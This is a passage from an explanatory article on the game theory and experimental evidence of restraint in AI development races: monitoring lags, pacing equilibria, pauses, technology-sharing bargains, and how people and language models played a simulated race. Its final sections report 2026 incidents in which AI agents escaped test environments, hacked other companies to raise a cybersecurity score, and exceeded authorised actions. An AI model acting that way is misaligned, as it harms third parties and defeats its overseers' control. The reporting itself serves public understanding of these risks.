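So far, each developer has noticed a breach after one period. Now let $L$ be the monitoring lag, the number of periods a developer can race alone before its rival notices and responds. The cheat collects its gain $L$ times before the losses begin, and the condition for restraint becomes

$$\delta^L \ge \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{loss}}$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint can last with a lag of up to 8 periods if the developers care only about their own profit. The longest lag falls to 2 periods at a relative weight of $w = 0.5$, and at $w = 0.9$ restraint fails even with a lag of one period.

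If periods are months, a factor of 0.9 implies extreme impatience, because a profit a year away would be worth only 28 percent of the same profit today. A monthly factor of 0.99 is closer to how companies usually discount, and it allows lags of 91 months at $w = 0$ and 28 months at $w = 0.5$. On these numbers, monitoring would hardly be a problem, because almost any company would discover a rival's secret project within seven years.

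Restraint is harder to sustain than the repeated game implies, because AI capability accumulates. A developer that has raced alone for a year has better models, and its rival doesn't catch up just by racing at the same speed from then on. In the repeated game, a developer that cheats loses its whole advantage when its rival starts racing, and the two go back to equal shares.

To see how much this matters, suppose the cheat races alone for one period and afterwards keeps a fraction $f$ of the extra sixth of the prize it won, however hard its rival races. Its payoff during the punishment is then $0.40 + f/6$ instead of 0.40, and restraint requires

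$$\delta \ge \frac{0.40}{1-f}$$

If a developer that cheats keeps a quarter of the extra share during the punishment, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.40 to 0.53. If it keeps half, the required factor rises to 0.80. If it keeps more than 60 percent, it earns more during the punishment than it would have earned by restraining, so the threat of punishment deters nobody.

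It isn't clear which of these cases AI resembles. RAND contrasts two views of artificial general intelligence. In one, rivals invest and imitate, so an early advantage erodes. In the other, the leader could keep its lead permanently. Threats of retaliation are much more useful if leads erode.

### Profits that grow and a safety line that moves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model capability as accumulating over time. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it stays the same during a pause. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ of less than 1. In the model, pacing means developing at speed $g$, so that capability rises as fast as the threshold.

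The risk of disaster depends on the capability of the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard may rise as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability $A_1$ and a rival with capability $A_2$ earns profits at the rate

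$$e^{aA_1 - bA_2}$$

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $a$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate $b$ (Fudenberg and Koh write $\alpha$ and $\beta$). Development costs nothing, so without the risk of disaster both firms would prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, and the game would be a Deadlock.

If both firms race, their profits grow at rate $a - b$. If both pace, they grow at rate $g(a-b)$. Pacing together therefore costs each firm growth of

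$$(1-g)(a-b)$$

and it removes the hazard. The firms prefer pacing if the hazard is larger than this.

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses growth of $(1-g)a$. This is more than it would lose if both slowed down, because it doesn't benefit from a slower rival. If the firm is ahead, slowing down removes the hazard for as long as its lead lasts, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above $(1-g)a$.

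These two cutoffs divide the model into three regions. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Are both firms pacing an equilibrium? | Are both firms racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | no | yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | yes | yes |
| above 1 | yes | no |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The table covers equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold. "Pacing" assumes that firms start level with each other and with the threshold.

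If the unit of time is a year, the cutoffs are very high. These firms race at any hazard below 0.5, which corresponds to a 39 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing. They accept such a risk because racing multiplies their profits by 2.7 every year, compared with 1.6 for pacing. With slower growth, the cutoff falls. If racing together made profits grow only 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, a hazard of about 10 percent a year would be enough to support pacing. The firms accept so much danger because they count a disaster only as an end to their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms counted any of the harm to society.

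Faster progress in safety also helps. If $g$ rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because the safe speed is closer to full speed and racing offers less extra growth. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances at almost full speed, so investment in safety research can make pacing possible but may not bring it about.

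### Why one firm's slowdown fails

Between the two cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader has a capability of 0.20 and is exactly at the safety threshold, while its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces and the rival races, the rival gains on the leader at a speed of 1/2 and catches up after 0.2 units of time.

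What the slowdown is worth to the leader depends on what happens next. All the values below are relative to its current rate of profit, with a discount rate of 3:

| What the leader does | What the rival does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| races immediately | (never catches up) | 0.345 |
| paces, then races | keeps racing | 0.340 |
| paces throughout | paces | 0.370 |

If the rival will keep racing anyway, the leader's slowdown brings a short period of safety but loses the entire lead, and the leader would have done better to race from the start. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent safety. On these numbers, the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will join in. The situation is much like a stag hunt, except that the leader has to go first and give up its lead to find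 out whether the rival will cooperate.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to wait while the firm that is behind races to catch up. A leader that is already above the threshold may therefore race for a while longer before it stops, to have a larger lead while the rival closes the gap.

Pacing can also come too late. Suppose the hazard is 0.75 everywhere above the threshold and the discount rate is 3. Two firms tied above the threshold would pause if safety research would catch up with them within about 0.085 units of time, or one month if the unit is a year. If it would take longer, they would race forever, because waiting would mean a long period without growth in which the disaster could still happen. With a discount rate of 1.5, they would wait up to 2.4 months. Both figures depend on the very fast growth in the example, but for any parameter values in this region, firms that overshoot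 the safe level by enough have no reason to stop.

### The grim trigger in continuous time

The equilibria above don't rely on punishment, since the firms ignore how they reached their current position. Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the past. One is the grim trigger, in which each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever after either firm departs from pacing.

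They prove that if the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)a$, permanent pacing from a tie at the safety threshold is an equilibrium outcome exactly when each firm prefers both pacing to both racing at every capability level the firms will reach. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, $(1-g)(a-b)$, so the ability to punish racing doesn't make pacing sustainable at lower hazards.

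In the running example, restraint required both a preference for mutual restraint and a discount factor of at least 0.40. Here the preference is enough because the rival responds instantly. Shortening the lag in the running example also leaves less time to profit from cheating, and as the lag approaches zero, any developer that prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing will restrain.

Cooperation between the firms doesn't always mean safety. Between the two cutoffs, sufficiently patient firms can sometimes both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Such an agreement would bring back the danger that pacing was supposed to remove. The danger they would tolerate is limited, at least when safety advances at more than half of full speed and firms discount the future enough. A firm can always pause and rely partly on its rival's fear of disaster, so no equilibrium can give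 it less than it would get by doing so. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date.

### The longest lag that sustains pacing

AI companies usually have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag $L$ between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see a model only when the firm deploys it, and only deployed models earn profits or create danger.

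A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but at the same speed, so the gap never closes. The cheat has higher profits than its rival from then on, until a disaster happens. If the hazard is constant at $\lambda$ above the threshold and the discount rate is $r$, cheating is worth

$$B(L) = \frac{1}{k} - \left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k + b(1-g)}\right)e^{-kL}, \qquad k = r - a + bg + \lambda$$

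and pacing is worth $1/(r - g(a-b))$. Between the two cutoffs, the first value rises with $L$ and the second doesn't change, so the longest lag that sustains pacing is the one at which they are equal. With $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $g = 1/2$ and $r = 3$, and a year as the unit of time, it is:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 1.1 months |
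| 0.75 | 3.2 months |
| 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| 1 or more | any lag |

A more dangerous technology allows slower monitoring because a firm that cheats is less likely to survive to benefit from its lead. If the firms are more patient, with $r = 1.5$, the longest monitoring lag that sustains restraint at a hazard of 0.75 rises from 3.2 to 7.5 months. With any lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard. When two firms race level with each other, both are at the frontier, so neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

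A firm could therefore gain by committing to reveal its progress before it deploys anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could report that progress. The evaluator wouldn't need the power to stop a project, because the rival's response would be the deterrent. But the evaluator would need to report quickly, and the rival would need to believe the reports.

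### When joint progress earns nothing

In the formula for profits, $b$ measures how much a firm loses from its rival's progress. As $b$ approaches $a$, the firms come close to dividing a market of fixed size, where progress by both leaves profits unchanged. Restraint might seem hopeless in such a market.

In this model, pacing becomes easier to sustain as $b$ approaches $a$. The lower cutoff, $(1-g)(a-b)$, falls towards zero, because firms that slow down together give up only the gain from advancing together, which is almost nothing. With $a = 2$, $b = 1.9$ and $g = 1/2$, pacing is an equilibrium at any effective hazard above 0.05, compared with 0.5 when $b$ is 1. The upper cutoff, $(1-g)a$, doesn't depend on $b$ and stays at 1. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium between 0.05 and 1, and the firms could easily end up racing.

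Pacing at a low hazard also requires fast monitoring. At a hazard of 0.1, with $b = 1.9$ and $r = 3$, the formula for $B(L)$ allows a monitoring lag of at most about a week. The limit is this short because a small lead is very valuable in a market of nearly fixed size, and a low hazard gives a developer that cheats a long time to profit from its lead.

Patience can sustain restraint when $b$ is close to $a$ but not when $w = 1$ in the running example, even though progress by both sides leaves a developer's payoff unchanged in both cases. When $b$ is close to $a$, two level firms still earn good profits. Each values those profits for their own sake, so each has a reason to avoid a disaster that would end them. A developer with $w = 1$ doesn't mind a disaster that ruins both, so it loses nothing by racing from a tie, and it gains a lead if its rival takes any time to respond.

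An agreement between firms that fear a shared disaster is thus harder to reach if the firms are spiteful or if the market grows quickly when everyone races. Intense competition for a fixed market does not in itself make agreement harder.

### Why monitoring may have to speed up during a pause

Fudenberg and Koh keep the lag fixed, but a given lag can become more dangerous as a pause goes on. In Gan's model of two countries that agree to pause, each country's stock of compute keeps growing even though neither uses it to build stronger models. A country that breaks the agreement later therefore has more compute to use.

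In the example, one country is six months ahead. If it paused alone, its rival would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. This is because the rival at first gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this runs out as the gap closes. A leader can therefore pause briefly on its own and stay ahead. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. After two years, a secret effort by the follower would need 5.7 months to reach the leader's frozen level.

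The monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is roughly inversely proportional to the time available to respond. At first, this monitoring uses up a little over half of the gain from cooperation. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months and the monitoring uses up the whole gain. From then on, at least one country would rather not cooperate.

Several changes would postpone that date. On Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5 if both countries carry out verified safety research during the pause, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Neither change alone would come close to covering the five-year pause by the United States and China in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as a test case. A limit on new chips might do more, because growth in compute shortens the time to respond.

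The agreement is also harder to keep when the rivals are more equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost more than the agreement is worth.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The threat to race can also support a different bargain, in which only the weaker side holds back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a competition in which new technologies bring private benefits but spread their risks widely. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up work on a particular kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

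The leader could also offer money. But if it keeps advancing while the laggard doesn't, the laggard eventually falls too far behind for its threat to race to be credible, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still has a chance. A single large payment in advance doesn't help, because the laggard could take it and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager conclude that technology-sharing bargains can work where promises of payment aren't credible, and that they don't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

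They also find that when technological preeminence is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example, different from their model, shows how both limits can arise. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. The laggard's own research would earn it another 0.20 even if it had no hope of winning, so it will race unless it gets something better. The leader can share technology worth up to 0.40 to the laggard, but would lose business worth a quarter of whatever value it shares.

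If the laggard has a 40 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.60 to it, and no amount of shared technology is enough. If it has a 2 percent chance, it would accept technology worth 0.22. But sharing that much would cost the leader 0.055, and the leader would gain only the 2 percent chance of victory that the laggard gives up. It would rather let the laggard race and probably lose. Only if the laggard's chance is between about 7 and 20 percent can they agree:

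| Laggard's chance of winning | Technology it would accept | Cost to the leader | Leader's gain from the deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.02 | leader refuses |
| 15% | 0.35 | 0.088 | 0.15 | deal |
| 40% | 0.60 | more than it can share | 0.40 | laggard races |

The lower limit depends on how much the leader fears an accident caused by the laggard. If the laggard's research also exposed the leader to an expected loss of 0.05, the leader would benefit from a deal even when the laggard had almost no chance of winning.

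The bargain also depends on keeping the shared technology separate from the forbidden technology. This may be difficult in AI, because the same chips and training methods serve many purposes. If the shared discoveries also help the laggard develop the technology it has promised not to build, it would need less time for a secret breakout. In Gan's model, that would raise the cost of monitoring. The leader has to share enough to make the laggard's threat last, but not so much that the leader can no longer respond in time if the laggard cheats.

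## What people and language models do in contest experiments

The models described so far assume that developers know what they want and calculate correctly. Economists have paid people to play contests since 1989, and most participants spend far more than the theory predicts. Researchers have recently run a simplified AI race with people, and then with language models.

### How much people overspend

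In Millner and Pratt's 1989 experiment, pairs of people competed for $8 in Tullock's contest with decisiveness 1. In the Nash equilibrium, self-interested players would spend $2 each. The participants spent significantly more on average, and individuals differed widely. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of this contest. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the Nash equilibrium level, by 10 to 256 percent, and the median excess was 72 percent. *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) still describes overspending as widespread.

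If players overspend by 72 percent, two players together spend 86 percent of the prize instead of 50 percent. Four players would together spend 129 percent instead of 75 percent, so the average player would lose money, as participants did in several of the studies.

The number of players matters a great deal. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim and colleagues that compared groups of two, four and nine. The last column below gives the excess that the theory of relative payoffs predicts for people who care only about the difference between their own profit and their rivals' average:

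| Players | Spending above Nash level | Total spending as part of the prize | Excess predicted for purely relative payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 4 | 61% | 121% | 33% |
| 9 | 230% | 293% | 13% |

Spite, with a relative weight of $w = 0.3$, could explain the result for pairs. But its effect should shrink as the group grows, and overspending rises instead. A simple wish to win doesn't explain this rise either, because if winning is worth a fixed bonus on top of the money, people should overspend by the same percentage in a group of any size.

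Mistakes explain the overspending better. If people chose at random any amount up to the value of the prize, they would spend half the prize on average, which exceeds the Nash level by 100 percent with two players, 167 percent with four and 406 percent with nine. Participants don't choose entirely at random, but even a little randomness pushes average spending above the Nash level.

Sheremeta tested this in 2011 by varying the spending limit. Four players competed for a prize of 120, so the Nash level was 22.5 either way. They spent 29.3 on average with a limit of 60 and 21.0 with a limit of 40. Random choice would give averages of 30 and 20. People with the higher limit also had more money, which may have made them spend more freely. The two studies in the survey that found no significant overspending also had limits well below the prize.

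### Spite and the wish to win

Mistakes explain only part of what people spend in contests. After 30 rounds of a four-player contest for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants to compete once more for a prize of zero. They still had to pay for any effort they made. More than 40 percent made some effort anyway, and those people had also tended to spend more when there was money to win. Some may have felt that the experimenter expected them to bid, and some may have been confused by both the earlier contest and this one.

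Some of the evidence for spite comes from experiments that measure it separately. Balafoutas and colleagues had participants choose between divisions of money, and found that spiteful people and people who disliked inequality worked harder in a later contest. Sheremeta also cites Herrmann and Orzen's 2008 work for this explanation. Mago and colleagues fitted a model to their participants' choices and estimated that 51 percent put some value on winning itself and 67 percent sought a higher payoff than others in their group.

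So a good part of the population seems to have a positive $w$. It is unclear how large $w$ is, because a model that leaves out mistakes will misclassify some of them as spite.

### A share is safer than a chance

People compete differently for a guaranteed share of a prize than for a chance of winning all of it, although in theory risk-neutral players treat the two alike. In an experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, which Sheremeta describes, some participants competed for a chance of winning and others for a proportional share, with the same Nash level of spending in both cases. Those who competed for a share spent closer to that level, moved towards it over time, and differed less from one another. Fallucchi and colleagues also found less overspending when participants competed for shares.

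A proportional share gives clearer feedback, since a player sees what each level of effort earns instead of just winning or losing. It also has no single winner, so no one gets the pleasure of winning. The spite represented by $w$ can't explain the difference, because a risk-neutral spiteful player should spend the same under both rules. If developers behave at all like these participants, they will waste more on a race for a single decisive prize than on an equally valuable market they can divide.

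### Repetition helps less than talking

In theory, patient players who meet repeatedly can hold back because they fear retaliation. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, looked for such restraint in the data from Sheremeta's 30 studies, from five Western countries. People who played only once overspent by about 45 percentage points more than people who played repeatedly against changing opponents. Chowdhury and Marini attribute the difference to learning, since players who never meet the same rival again have no reason to collude.

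Players who kept the same opponent overspent about as much as those whose opponents changed. The estimated difference is under 1 percentage point, but the margin of error is roughly 24 points either way, so the comparison could have missed modest collusion. It also isn't a fair test of retaliation if participants know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so players have no reason to hold back in it, and by the same logic no reason to hold back in earlier rounds.

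Communication has a much clearer effect. Sheremeta reports that when Cason and colleagues let two contestants talk, the contestants usually agreed to make almost no effort. In other experiments, people avoided the contest by paying the rival to stay out or by tossing a coin, even when they were free to ignore the result.

### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against another participant. With the payoffs given earlier, an unsafe round advanced a company 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid 1.4 more than a safe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

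Only a company that won or shared the prize of 100 units could lose everything in a setback. Its risk was the fraction of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a company that was unsafe in a third of its rounds faced a 20 percent risk when the maximum was 60 percent.

The earlier thresholds, 51.5 percent for mutual safety to become an equilibrium and 92.1 percent for mutual racing to stop being one, apply to companies that are either always safe or always unsafe. People can also respond to each other, which changes the prediction. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, a company that is unsafe once and then safe beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Its risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so it expects about 99 units, compared with 59 if it had stayed safe. Being always safe is therefore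 never an equilibrium when companies can use such strategies.

Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. When the risk is 10 or 60 percent, companies start unsafe and stay unsafe against each other in every equilibrium. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for companies to start safe and then copy. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a company using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and collects 16.6 units over nine rounds without any risk. Matching the rival from the start would bring a 90 percent risk and an average of 6.8 units.

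A simulation in which successful strategies spread predicts that unsafe choices will make up 99, 98 and 2 percent of the total at the three levels. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the comparison between the 60 and 90 percent levels in advance, and they found no difference where the simulation predicted a sharp fall. Their simulation comes closer to the data only when they add so much randomness that success hardly affects which strategies spread.

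People took more risks at the 10 percent level, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent level. A separate test of willingness to gamble didn't predict who would be unsafe.

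### The effect of being behind

The clearest pattern is that people tended to copy their rival's last choice. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice (its probability divided by that of a safe one) were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The size of this effect depends on the method. For participants who had just been safe, the main analysis gives a factor of 1.8. An alternative analysis, which allows for some pairs being generally more unsafe than others, gives 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

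The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, refers to a different result, which holds only in some situations. When both participants had just made safe choices, each step a participant was ahead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association is statistically significant only if the analysis also includes the participant's choice in the first round. After their own unsafe choice, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, there is no sign that trailing made people less safe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

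Any such effect would also have a simpler explanation than "fear of falling behind". A company that is certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so each unsafe round earns it another 1.4 units. For the leader in a nine-round race, one more unsafe round adds 1.1, 6.7 or 10 percentage points of risk, depending on the maximum. With winnings of about 110 units, that is an expected loss of roughly 1.2, 7 or 11 units, so a leader with a comfortable lead should play safe at the two higher levels.

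In ordinary contests, trailing has the opposite effect. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports good experimental support for a "discouragement effect", in which weaker players give up and spend less. Players in these contests pay for their effort whether or not they win. Whether a struggling AI developer gives up or cuts corners on safety may depend on whether its situation is more like these contests or the previous kind, since buying more chips costs money while skipping safety tests saves it.

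### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this race. Each model played 30 two-player races, with copies of the same model playing both companies. The paper's title calls these frontier models, although five of the seven belong to product lines designed to be small or fast.

For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The simulated forecast and the human results are included for comparison:

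| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated forecast | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose the unsafe option in 33 and 22 percent of the first five rounds, respectively. Opus 5 chose it nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

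GPT-5.4-nano has about the same average as people, but the rival's last move is much less useful for predicting its next choice. In a classifier that Pham and colleagues trained to predict that choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 51 percent for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was the model most like people in this respect, but it was far more cautious overall.

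People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven. All of Opus 5's races and 93 percent of Sonnet 5's fit two patterns, both of which begin with a safe round by each side.

A line in the prompt could override most of the results in the table. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The table therefore doesn't measure how much each model values safety.

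Only the two small OpenAI models played in larger groups, for a total of 180 races. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither result shows the steady increase in danger that many race models predict. But the payoffs also fell as the group grew, so these races don't isolate the effect of adding a rival.

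Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last. With a risk-seeking executive, it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal happened because unsafe companies move faster and so end up in the lead. The comparison is also weakened because every company is tied for the lead in the first round, so all opening moves count as choices by leaders.

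It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a round would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters also changed its choices. Pham and colleagues conclude that strategic safety in these races is not a fixed property of a language model, and that researchers should check understanding before they call a model's play strategic or human-like. They consider their results exploratory.

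### Self-interest or relative payoffs

Neither set of researchers measured how much players minded a rival's success, but the theory gives some guidance on what to expect. With only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies, the switch points depend on the relative weight:

| Relative weight $w$ | Both safe is an equilibrium above | Both unsafe is an equilibrium below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5% | 92.1% |
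| 0.5 | 73.5% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% |

A player who cares only about the difference in earnings should be unsafe at all three levels of risk in the experiment. A self-interested player ($w = 0$) should be unsafe at 10 percent, but could be safe at 60 or 90 percent if the rival is too. People's choices changed, if at all, between 10 and 60 percent, which fits $w = 0$ slightly better than the higher weights. But the change was only 8 percentage points, and with the copying strategies, the predicted change for a self-interested player moves to somewhere between 60 and 90 percent, where people's behaviour didn't change.

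Among the language models, Opus 5 comes closest to what self-interest predicts. The falling rates of the Gemini models also count against a pure concern with relative payoffs. GPT-5-nano fits neither theory, because it was mostly safe even at 10 percent, where both theories predict racing. Because each model played against a copy of itself, two cautious companies met far more often than they would in a race between different models.

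In laboratory contests, unlike in the AI race, people clearly spend more than self-interest predicts. Purely relative payoffs don't fit their behavior either, as the results for larger groups and proportional shares show. Participants are probably best described as mostly self-interested people who make mistakes, many of whom also enjoy winning or dislike being beaten.

### What the games leave out

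Participants in the AI race experiment with humans competed for a prize worth £2, had two minutes for each decision, and could earn a bonus of at most £5 from the whole session. Most laboratory contests use students and similarly small sums, which the experimenter usually provides. Price and Sheremeta found that people spend less in a contest if they have to earn the money first. AI companies spend a good deal of their investors' money, and could resemble either people who earned their money or people who were given it.

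The setback in the AI race also hits only the company that took the risk. If it wiped out both companies' earnings, a trailing company could no longer take risks without losing anything, and its rival's recklessness could wipe out its earnings too. Neither experiment shows whether people would then be more careful, or would give up on safety because the other side might cause the disaster anyway.

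Finally, each player is one person or one model, with no board, safety team or shareholders to persuade. An organisation might be more level-headed, but in the studies covered by Sheremeta's 2018 review, groups competing against groups overspend even more than individuals do, perhaps because people are generous to their own side and hostile to the other. However, each member of those groups decided how much to contribute, and no one was assigned to limit the group's spending.

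## How AI developers acted on restraint in 2026

In the models, developers hold back more easily if they believe that one company's disaster would hurt them all, if they can see each other's progress, if a company that breaks away can expect a response, and if few capable rivals stay outside the agreement. In 2026, several developers held back for days or weeks at a time, and their leaders called for rules that would bind everyone. But by early December, no developers had announced an agreed limit on speed.

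| 2026 | Step | Unilateral, matched or conditional | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead over competitors | conditional | nothing yet |
| July | Employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow development | joint request | nothing |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some training after their agents' break-ins | unilateral | speed, for weeks |
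| 12 September | Anthropic promises outside evaluators access, and OpenAI follows | matched | nothing, audits only |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | unilateral | speed, for 11 days |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China | joint | nothing |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | unilateral | release |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | joint, voluntary | nothing, controls and audits only |
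| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model | unilateral | speed, for at least six weeks |

None of these steps came with an agreed penalty for going back on it.

### Promises with conditions

In February, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that version 3.0 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

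The frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model similarly can be careful only when it is far enough ahead. Anthropic may rarely be that far ahead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

By June, Anthropic was offering to pause on a different condition. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This condition requires a way to check on rivals, which a company doesn't need if it pauses only when it has a lead. Anthropic saw little point in stopping alone, which "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market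 leader was publicly offering to halt its most lucrative products.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

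### Pauses after the break-ins

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

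OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* added that the company had kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and on 31 August the company said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

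On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with testing and internal work in which they could use tools. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By OpenAI's count, the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

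OpenAI also shelved the public release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

All the pauses in training limited speed, but each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI's September pause was also for repairs and lasted until they were finished. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing would have to continue for as long as capability grows.

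### The September declarations

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. The danger he described is close to a shared hazard in the contest models.

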